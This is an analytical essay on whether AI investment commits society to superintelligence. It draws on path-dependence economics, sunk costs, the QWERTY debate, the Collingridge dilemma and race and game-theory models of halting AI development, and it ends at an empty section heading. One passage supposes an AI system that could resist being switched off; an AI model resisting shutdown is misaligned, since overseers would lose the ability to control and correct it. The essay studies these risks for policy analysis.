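# Whether investment in AI commits society to a path toward superintelligence

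## The argument that investment makes superintelligence hard to avoid

Companies, governments and research institutions now spend very large sums on artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers argue that this spending carries society towards superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of any human being, and that by the time the dangers are clear it may be too late to stop or change course. The best-known versions of this argument date from the 1990s, before spending reached its current level.

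### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. The intellect could run on one computer, on many, or on cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual could, but they perform far worse than one brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

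Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, defines it as AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. The survey draws a sharp line between narrow AI and AGI for simplicity, without assuming that the real difference is so sharp.

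The other terms come from economics. Path dependence means that earlier choices change which later choices are likely or affordable. A city that lays out its suburbs for cars can still add a railway, but the railway will cost more. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which changing course costs more than the people involved will pay, even if another course would serve them better. A sunk cost is money that someone has spent and cannot recover.

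People often treat sunk costs as reasons in themselves to keep spending. Suppose a company has put $10 billion into a data centre that needs another $2 billion. If the finished building will earn $5 billion, the company should finish it, because spending $2 billion more will bring in $5 billion, even though the project as a whole loses $7 billion. If the building will earn only $1 billion, the company should abandon it, despite the $10 billion already spent. Executives may continue anyway, out of pride or fear of their shareholders. Past spending is a sound reason to continue only where it has produced something that makes the next step cheap or valuable.

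### Why the money might keep coming

Most of Bostrom's paper concerns hardware and neuroscience. He estimated that human-level intelligence would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and worked out when computers might reach that speed. Towards the end he asked whether people would choose to build superintelligence once it was technically feasible, and he was fairly confident that they would.

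His main reason is that each step toward superintelligence is profitable or useful in itself. A firm that makes a better chip or program can sell it, and will keep investing in the next generation as long as it faces competition and can make a profit. Consumers want better medicines, entertainment, and relief from boring or dangerous work. Armed forces also have a strong motive to pursue the technology. And each step differs only slightly from the last, so opponents of the technology have no natural point at which to call for a halt.

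The argument gets its force from requiring only that each investor want the next product, even if nobody wants superintelligence. But it also requires every step to be profitable, including those that cost far more than the last. A single step that cost more than it returned could stop private investment, whatever lay beyond it. Bostrom conceded something close to this in a note on the chip industry, where he said that funding would level out sooner or later and that this could slow progress. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on the decades in which funding for AI research shrank. The lack of a natural stopping point is also weaker evidence than it looks, since legislators set speed limits and voting ages without natural dividing lines, and most people accept them.

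He limited this claim to AI up to the human level, where he expected the forces behind AI to overpower any resistance easily. He thought strong political opposition was conceivable once AI reached or passed that level, since people might see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy or survival of their species. Something similar has since appeared. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

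Bostrom still thought the opposition would probably lose, because some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced biological humans, and because profit, curiosity and ideology might be strong enough to prevent governments from agreeing on a ban and making it work. However, in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

All of this depends on future payoffs. Investment follows demand, and if demand collapsed, nothing in the argument would keep the money coming. The claim that investment *itself* commits society needs a further mechanism, such as half-built assets, contracts that are costly to leave, or the political influence of a large industry. The older literature has little on this. The closest is a remark by Sotala and Yampolskiy, building on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that research may show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe,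 and that it would be better to learn this before developers have invested heavily in them. They assume, plausibly but without argument, that a bad design is harder to give up once people have paid for it.

### Whether a ban could hold

Five years before that paper, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "the Singularity" for the upheaval that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation gives such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that those who forbid it only ensure that someone else gets it first.

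Vinge's reason supports only part of his conclusion. "Someone else gets it first" is a good reason for one country to doubt a ban that it adopts alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt a ban that every capable party joins and can police. The situation he describes is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would do better if all stopped. (News coverage of the AI companies now uses the phrase too, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).) People sometimes escape such dilemmas by making agreements they can enforce. Vinge needed to show that they could not do so here, but he mostly asserted it. He did leave people some influence over how superintelligence begins, noting that even the largest avalanche starts with something small and that humans set the initial conditions.

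*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) restates this argument. The essay was written for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and ends with an advertisement for engineers. It compares civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. It also responds to two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. It argues that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. It also argues that the absence of human cloning tells us little, because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

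The Mechanize essay's reply about substitutes is a good one. Its reply about cloning is weaker, because if a technology that nobody has built is just one that nobody has built yet, it is hard to say what would refute the thesis. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the essay's determinism outright and holds that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. The Mechanize essay also predicts the full automation of human work, which AGI might be enough to achieve without superintelligence.

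Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss bans as a form of relinquishment, which means abandoning technological development that could lead to AGI. The idea goes back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who wanted war to the death on machines. More recently, the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed banning certain dangerous aspects of a technology while letting general work proceed. Anthony Berglas proposed limiting the power of new processors and destroying existing ones, but later decided this could not be done. Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories, which regulators could easily find.

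The environmental writer Bill McKibben offered several precedents for a ban: China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the first two did not last, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They add that DDT and CFCs had reasonable alternatives, which AGI probably lacks, and that American farmers widely grow modified crops. They also report the sociologist James Hughes's objection that an outlawed technology moves to other countries, and that with AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous research. They conclude that relinquishment is not viable because nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology of this kind.

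"For good" is a demanding test. A halt that held for decades and then lapsed would fail it, but would still be a success for anyone who wanted time to make AI safe. In the same survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favour regulation because many technologies have come under international rules. They also observe that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which inspectors might detect without elaborate surveillance. This suggests that big spending need not make AI harder to control, since a cheap path to superintelligence would be harder to police than an expensive one.

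### Three links, and how each can fail

The claim that investment commits society to superintelligence, and does so dangerously, is a chain with three links:

1. Funding for AI sustains itself.
2. The funded work leads on to superintelligence.
3. People see the need to stop only when stopping is no longer practical.

Self-sustaining funding is the most familiar of these. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing that there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made, and that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. But investors will keep funding AI only while they believe they can make that money. If disappointing revenue drove them away, their investment would no longer lead to superintelligence, even if the research they abandoned would eventually have produced it.

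Investment could also continue without producing superintelligence. Bostrom thought superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, because AI systems would help to build better ones, faster processors would speed up their thinking, and one system could copy another's skills without repeating the training. Sotala and Yampolskiy add an economic reason to expect AGI in the first place. As narrow AI takes over routine tasks, the remaining work calls for flexibility, so the reward for general systems grows. They also cite doubters, including the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who knew of no good example of an algorithm that could be improved indefinitely. Vinge himself described how the Singularity might never come. Hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design. Investors might still profit greatly from the resulting machines,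 which would be very powerful even though nothing in them ever "woke up".

Warnings may come late. Amodei wrote in 2026 that good policy had been hard to design while AI's radical effects were still in the future and unclear. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author, cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy, suggested that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the prospect of AGI obvious to the public. Full human-level AGI might then arrive much sooner than negotiators could agree on a treaty. Progress can also look slower than it is. If human work sets the pace of AI development, reducing the human share from all of the work to half doubles the speed, but reducing it from half to a hundredth multiplies the speed by fifty. (Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey gives the second figure as ninety-nine.) Observers used to the doubling would have little warning of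 the larger increase. Still, a warning could come early. A frightening accident with a system well short of AGI might persuade governments to act while halting development was still relatively easy. Society could then avoid superintelligence even if AI funding was self-sustaining and continued development would have led there.

The conclusion that superintelligence is hard to avoid depends on some version of the third link as well as the first two, because people who saw the danger in time could choose to stop. If each link had an 80% probability given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about 51%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that three steps can each seem likely while all three together are only about as likely as not. Superintelligence could still arrive if the chain broke, for example if someone found a cheaper method after a funding crash.

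### What "commits" can mean

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims of different strength. The weakest is that investment makes superintelligence *likely*, or more likely than it would be without the spending. A stronger claim is that investment makes the path to superintelligence *hard to reverse*. Someone could still stop, but would have to write off assets, lose revenue or give ground to a rival. The strongest is that investment makes the path *irreversible*, so that no company, government or coalition could halt it without losses greater than it could bear.

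Bostrom argued, with hedges, that superintelligence is likely. Amodei's claim that restraint is very difficult is about cost. Vinge claimed that the path is irreversible if superhuman intelligence is possible at all, and Barnett and colleagues claim the same of full automation, though they grant that people can delay it. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, cancelling a data centre might cost its owner billions, but the owner might still cancel it.

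An industry is locked in when stopping it would bring greater losses than people are willing to accept, and what they will accept depends on how frightened they are. An industry that nobody would shut down over a mild worry might close quickly over a grave one. How locked in AI development is therefore depends partly on how clearly and how soon people see the danger, and not only on its contracts and buildings.

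### What would count as evidence

As long as investors expect good returns, rising spending is poor evidence that funding sustains itself, because ordinary demand explains the increase. A better test is how companies respond when their expected returns fall. If they kept spending because contracts bound them or half-built sites were cheaper to finish than to abandon, that would support the claim, but it would count against the claim if they cut their budgets within a few months and lost little by it.

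Success on any single test is weak evidence for or against the claim that funded work will lead to superintelligence. Stronger support would be if systems trained for one purpose kept improving at unrelated ones, and if AI took over a growing share of AI research and the research sped up accordingly. Evidence against the claim would be if general ability did not improve for a long time despite high spending and strong product sales, or if money shifted to specialised systems because they were more profitable.

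The claim that people will see the need to stop too late is the hardest to test in advance, since the decisive case would be the disaster itself, but smaller cases can provide evidence. If most decision-makers accepted a warning but showed no restraint, or abandoned it as soon as one party broke ranks, that would support the claim. A halt would count against the claim if it covered the dangerous work and held while rivals stood to gain by cheating. If a single company stopped for a few weeks, that would show that it could stop, but not what its competitors would do if it stopped for a year.

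## Economic and game-theoretic models of when a technology becomes hard to abandon

If investment commits society to superintelligence, stopping must be harder after the money has been spent than before. Economists, historians and game theorists have described several ways this can happen. Users may gravitate to whatever most other people use, and a half-built project may cost less to finish than to drop. A developer that would rather stop may also keep going because it fears a rival. Small numerical examples can illustrate most of these ideas and make it easier to see which of their assumptions fit AI.

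### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled what happens when two new technologies compete to replace an old one and each gets better as more people adopt it. He described the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and its best-known version is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Economists call improvement through adoption increasing returns. It can come from experience, as when aircraft designers learn from planes already in service, or from compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a railway that gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to.

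In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks whichever technology, A or B, has the higher payoff at that moment, and then keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds a fixed amount to its payoff.

Consider someone who prefers B. Let a and b be what the two technologies are worth to her before anyone has adopted them, and let g be the gain from each earlier adopter. If m people already have A and n people have B, she chooses A when

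a + gm > b + gn

which rearranges to

m − n > (b − a) / g

Someone who naturally prefers B will choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds B's natural advantage divided by the gain per adopter. If B is worth 10 more to her and each adopter adds 2, A needs a lead of more than 5. If 21 people have A and 15 have B, A's lead of 6 is worth 12 to her, which outweighs her preference of 10. People who naturally prefer A choose it anyway, so from this point on everyone chooses A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a modelling paper, gives the same derivation and calls the threshold a point of no return.

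Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If the two groups have equally strong preferences, B takes the whole market once it leads by 6, and each technology has a 50% chance of winning. This takes 36 adopters on average, if people who are indifferent choose their natural favourite. If those who prefer A value it at 20 more than B instead of 10, B needs a lead of 11, and A wins 11 times out of 17. B still wins about a third of the time, purely because of the order in which adopters happened to arrive.

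In this model, the subsidy needed to reverse lock-in grows with A's lead. A subsidy of just over 2 on B would win back the people who prefer it when A leads by 6, but the subsidy has to exceed 190 when A leads by 100. Small taxes and subsidies that could have decided early on which technology dominated have no effect later, though Arthur noted that a large enough subsidy could drive out the dominant technology. He also found exceptions to lock-in. The two technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption level off, and they do share it if returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power, where engineers run out of good places for dams.

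Economists have used the model to explain many outcomes, including the spread of one type of nuclear reactor. Its most important limitation for AI is that nobody can refuse both technologies, because Arthur assumed that an adopter's old equipment wears out and must be replaced with A or B at once. The model can therefore explain why one approach to AI might crowd out another, but it cannot show that society must have AI at all. If the option of using neither were added, a firm that would be better off by 10 without AI, but gains 2 from each other firm that uses it, would not adopt it until six others had. The model does not show whether other firms' use of AI really makes it more valuable in this way.

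Arthur also assumed that nobody owns or promotes either technology, whereas AI companies set prices, advertise and lobby. His adopters consider only their own payoffs, so the model doesn't describe the choice facing a government worried about harm to everyone else.

### QWERTY and its critics

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) recounts the best-known example of lock-in, the arrangement of letters on a keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and completed the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and during that decade rivals sold typewriters that did not need the layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

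David's explanation centres on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist if many offices used it. The cost of using QWERTY therefore fell as it spread. Retraining typists was also expensive, while changing keyboards was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

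Paul David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which had apparently shown that typists who switched to August Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine, they described how they eventually found a copy of the Navy report.

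The Navy report compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout with 18 who had further training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group improved by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute, and the QWERTY group by 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while it compared the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut that group's measured gain by almost half. They also cite a later keyboard researcher's report that Dvorak, then a Navy officer and the owner of the layout's patent, had run the experiment himself.

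Some critics think harmful lock-in is much rarer than economists have claimed. People left mainframes for personal computers, and DOS for Windows, when they had good reason to. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for harmful lock-in in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the blog Jane Takes On History, quotes their conclusion that the effect is a far bigger problem for theorists than for real markets. Their experiment is useful evidence about how people choose between products, but a laboratory cannot easily reproduce decades of accumulated equipment and skill.

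Later research on the keyboard partly supports both sides. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) tested several claims about QWERTY's origins and found strong support for David's arguments. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) found that the layout and its foreign versions were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. These findings are compatible because small events can lock in a good design as easily as a bad one.

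For AI, the more useful question is what it takes to leave an established technology. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of research notes, staying with the old one is a stable outcome unless the present value of the gain from the new technology exceeds the cost of switching. On this view, lock-in protects a technology against slightly better rivals but not much better ones, which fits Liebowitz and Margolis's examples.

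But their optimism does not easily extend to halting AI development. Someone who switches to a better computer gets the benefit herself, whereas a company that stops building dangerous AI takes the loss itself while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from avoiding a disaster. Markets could be very good at replacing inferior products and still do little to stop dangerous AI development. The keyboard is also weak evidence for the opposite view. David himself warned that his story did not establish how much of the world works this way.

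### Momentum and the Collingridge dilemma

Arthur's model concerns buyers, but organisations also form around large technologies and want to keep them going. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, called this technological momentum. Society can shape a young technology fairly easily, but the technology becomes the stronger influence of the two as it gathers skilled workers, specialised machines, huge structures and bureaucracies.

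One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it expanded its production of synthetic ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. When the war ended, BASF had large plants and a staff skilled in high-pressure chemistry, but much less demand for ammonia. Its engineers looked for other uses for their skills, and went on to make methanol and later petrol from coal.

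This supports the idea that AI funding could outlive its original purpose. If chatbots disappointed their investors, the engineers and data centres would still be there, and their managers would look for other uses for them. But BASF's momentum led it to products it had not set out to make, and an AI industry under similar pressure could turn to drug design or advertising as easily as to superintelligence. Hughes also did not think momentum made a system unstoppable. He believed people could redirect one by putting pressure on several of its parts at once. His account is hard to test because it generalises from cases and gives no threshold at which a system becomes too big to redirect.

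David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is close to the claim that people will see the need to stop AI too late.

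Suppose a technology might cause $100 billion of damage. At first, the evidence suggests a 2% chance of this, so the expected loss is $2 billion. Stopping would cost $3 billion, so a government that compares the two figures lets the technology go ahead. Years later, the evidence suggests a 50% chance, and the expected loss is $50 billion. But stopping would now cost $80 billion, so the government again does nothing.

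The result depends on the size of the damage. If the technology might cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $20 billion early on and $500 billion later, and the government should stop it at either point. Some people fear that superintelligence would be worse than this by any measure. If they are right, the cost of stopping would be a poor reason to continue, even late in development. A failure to stop would need another explanation, such as disbelief, rivalry, or decision-makers who would not bear the losses.

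Collingridge thought that people should rely less on predicting harm and more on keeping technologies easy to change. Flexibility can be worth paying for even when the danger looks remote. In the $100 billion example, suppose the early 2% estimate reflects a 4% chance that later evidence will point to a 50% risk and a 96% chance that it will point to none. Suppose also that spending $0.5 billion now, perhaps on contracts that are easier to cancel, would reduce the later cost of stopping from $80 billion to $30 billion. If the evidence then pointed to a 50% risk, stopping would avoid an expected loss of $50 billion for $30 billion, a net gain of $20 billion. A 4% chance of that gain is worth $0.8 billion, which is more than the $0.5 billion spent on flexibility.

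AI fits Collingridge's dilemma imperfectly because people foresaw at least the general danger of superintelligence long before the current spending began. Vinge and Bostrom wrote about it in the 1990s, but they lacked evidence strong enough to persuade everyone else. Collingridge's late stage, at which control is difficult but still possible, also might not exist for an AI system that could resist being switched off.

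### When it makes sense to finish a losing project

Stopping gets more expensive partly because some projects are already half-built. As in the earlier sunk-cost example, the only cost that matters is the money still to be spent, which shrinks as construction goes on.

Take a data centre that will cost $10 billion and that the company expects to earn $14 billion. After it has spent $6 billion, demand weakens and expected earnings fall to $7 billion. If the company stops, it loses the $6 billion. If it spends the remaining $4 billion, it earns $7 billion and loses $3 billion overall. Finishing is the better choice, even though the same forecast would have killed the project on the first day. As construction goes on, the forecast has to get worse and worse before stopping makes sense:

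| Already spent | Still to spend | Finish if expected earnings exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $3 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| $6 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $9 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If expected earnings fell to $3 billion with $4 billion still to spend, finishing would add $1 billion to the loss. Finishing anyway to avoid wasting the $6 billion already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

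Resale values and contracts can change whether the company should finish building. When expected earnings are $7 billion, finishing is worth $3 billion from that point on, so the company should stop if it can sell the half-built site for more than $3 billion. When expected earnings are only $3 billion, finishing loses $1 billion, but that is still cheaper than stopping if the cancellation penalty is $1.5 billion. Whether an AI company should finish a project therefore depends a good deal on the terms of its contracts.

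This reasoning applies to one building at a time. With expected earnings of $7 billion, the company would finish the current data centre but not start another that cost $10 billion. Sensible decisions to finish existing projects could keep funding going for a few years after investors lost confidence, but funding would become self-sustaining only if each project made the next one cheaper or more valuable. If the first site's power lines and staff brought the cost of a second data centre down to $6 billion, for example, the company would build it.

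### A race to build AI first

The analysis so far covers a company with no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety.

Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

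When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the solution is short. Suppose all the teams have the same safety level and one of them reduces its own by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by the maximum capability, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and with n teams it wins one time in n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

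safety = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. In the other, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team always wins. It takes just enough care that the second team gains nothing by undercutting it, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would run a 70% risk of disaster. The formulas for the three versions give these chances of disaster:

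| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Teams know their own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, while lower enmity makes it safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits, which would make losing less painful. The race is also safer when skill matters more than risk-taking, as in the last row. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

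Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone could not explain this behaviour. However, participants in an experiment have far less at stake than a company or a government does.

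The percentages in the table depend on values of enmity and capability that nobody knows, so they are not forecasts. The model also cannot show that a race is impossible to stop, because its teams have no option to stop and somebody always builds the AI. It assumes that any team willing to go slowly can achieve perfect safety, which may be too optimistic. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents another race model, in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that affects only themselves. This fits a failed product much better than a disaster that harms everybody.

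In the model, the teams could gain a lot from an agreement. With two teams, an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 1 and no knowledge, neither team would take full precautions alone, and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had to take full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5.

### When two rivals can both stop

Whether rivals could agree to stop altogether depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. In a simple model, two developers, Alpha and Beta, each decide whether to stop or continue. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is Alpha's payoff and the second is Beta's. Which outcomes are stable depends only on the ranking of each developer's payoffs.

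In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for Alpha is to continue while Beta stops:

| | Beta stops | Beta continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alpha continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alpha does better by continuing whether Beta stops (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for Beta, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. A promise to stop would not hold unless someone enforced it.

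Now suppose both developers think that powerful AI is dangerous even for the winner, so that continuing alone is worth only 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate:

| | Beta stops | Beta continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alpha continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Beta stops, Alpha now does better by stopping too, so mutual stopping is stable. But mutual continuing is also stable, because a developer who stops alone gets 0. Alpha should stop only if it thinks Beta is more than 50% likely to stop. Two developers who fear AI could therefore still keep building it because each expects the other to.

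An agreement can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by penalizing a developer who continues alone. A penalty worth more than 1 outweighs the gain from cheating. If the penalty is worth 4, inspectors need to catch more than a quarter of cheats. Mutual stopping can also hold without a penalty if Alpha and Beta face the same choice repeatedly, each would respond to cheating by continuing in every later round, and the chance of another round is at least a third. But a developer who believed that superintelligence would end the contest for good would have less to fear from retaliation.

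*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy would also make a halt harder to enforce, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing cannot punish cheating. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. Both can be right, since the information needed to verify a halt might increase the danger if the halt failed and the race resumed.

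Which table describes AI is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and reject it. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, Vinge's warning that someone else will get there first is much weaker, because getting there first is less valuable than he supposed. But stability depends on what governments and companies *believe* the payoffs to be, so leaders who wrongly thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma would act as though they were.

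The tables also include only Alpha and Beta. If a halt required ten developers to comply, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, all ten would comply only about 35% of the time.

### Dafoe on competition and technological determinism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, considered rivalry over longer periods in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops according to its own logic and society has to adapt. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. Dafoe thought determinism could be wrong about particular places and decades but roughly right about large regions over long periods.

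His main reason was economic and military competition. A country can turn down a useful technology, but a rival that adopts it may grow richer or win the next war. The country that refused then either loses territory and influence or adopts the technology to avoid losing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence as AI improves, summarises this view as saying that competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. It also quotes a bleaker version from MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

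Competition selects technologies in this way only when the technology gives its users a real advantage over those who do without it, the advantage comes soon enough to matter, those who fall behind suffer for it, and nobody has the power to impose a rule on all the competitors. The theory therefore explains the adoption of rifles much better than it explains the adoption of wedding customs.

AI that writes software or guides weapons could easily meet these conditions, because competitors can see what it does for its users. It is less clear whether superintelligence would meet them. If its builders could not control it, it would be a terrible disadvantage to them, but competition could not eliminate it for that reason until someone had built it. Competition rewards the next useful system, which leads to superintelligence only if there are useful systems all along the way. Dafoe's mechanism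 therefore strengthens Bostrom's argument that each step is worth taking on its own, but both depend on that assumption.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites *War and Technology*, in which the historian Alex Roland argued that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. The paper also describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, helped to create a military–industrial complex that then directed money to other research with military potential. This looks like the momentum Hughes described, and it began with a government decision. Roland and Dafoe may disagree less than it seems, since a country can be free to refuse a weapon and still be badly harmed by refusing it alone. Dafoe's account is weakest where there are only a few serious competitors, because two governments can negotiate in a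 way that hundreds of firms or warring states cannot.

### Whether belief in inevitability makes itself true

People who call AI inevitable might help make it so, depending on the payoffs. Suppose Alpha and Beta are in a stag hunt, and each thinks the other is 60% likely to stop. Both stop. If they then read several essays by people confident that nobody can stop AI, and their estimates fall to 40%, both continue and the prediction comes true. In a prisoner's dilemma the essays would make no difference, because Alpha and Beta would continue whatever they expected each other to do. Predictions of inevitability can therefore be self-fulfilling only if the rivals would stop when they trusted each other to stop, which people who believe in inevitability tend to deny.

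Expectations can also affect investment. Arthur thought that when returns increase strongly enough, a belief about which technology will win can come true even if it has little basis, and David made the same point about typewriters. An AI company that persuades investors that it will succeed can build the data centres that make success more likely. But investors' confidence cannot keep customers paying indefinitely for something they do not find useful, or supply a scientific idea that researchers lack. It can therefore sustain a race much more easily than it can guarantee that the race leads to superintelligence. The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can even help prevent it, if it frightens people into agreeing to limit AI development.

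Other critics think the belief is self-serving. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), which is about information retrieval research, describes computing researchers who take an AI future for granted and are reluctant to challenge the industry's account of it. They are then left trying to moderate or delay the harm from technologies they could have opposed. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see technologies as unavoidable, and connects this to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval in advance. He stresses that determinism has an antidemocratic slant, because citizens have nothing to vote on if the future is already settled.

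This criticism fits the Mechanize essay well, since it ends with an advertisement for engineers. But a claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Vinge and Bostrom made similar arguments in the 1990s, before there was an AI boom to profit from. Not everyone with money at stake argues that advanced AI is inevitable, either. For example, 1,200 AI employees asked for tools to slow its development. Campaigners for a ban also have an interest in persuading people that bans work.

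One way to test whether a company really believes that nothing can stop AI is to see whether it lobbies against limits on the technology. A company that believed this would have less reason to spend money fighting those limits. The test is imperfect, because a law that failed to stop AI worldwide could still ruin the companies it applied to. A company might also be certain that someone will build superintelligence and still care a great deal about who does.

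## Historical cases: technologies that kept their funding and technologies that were dropped

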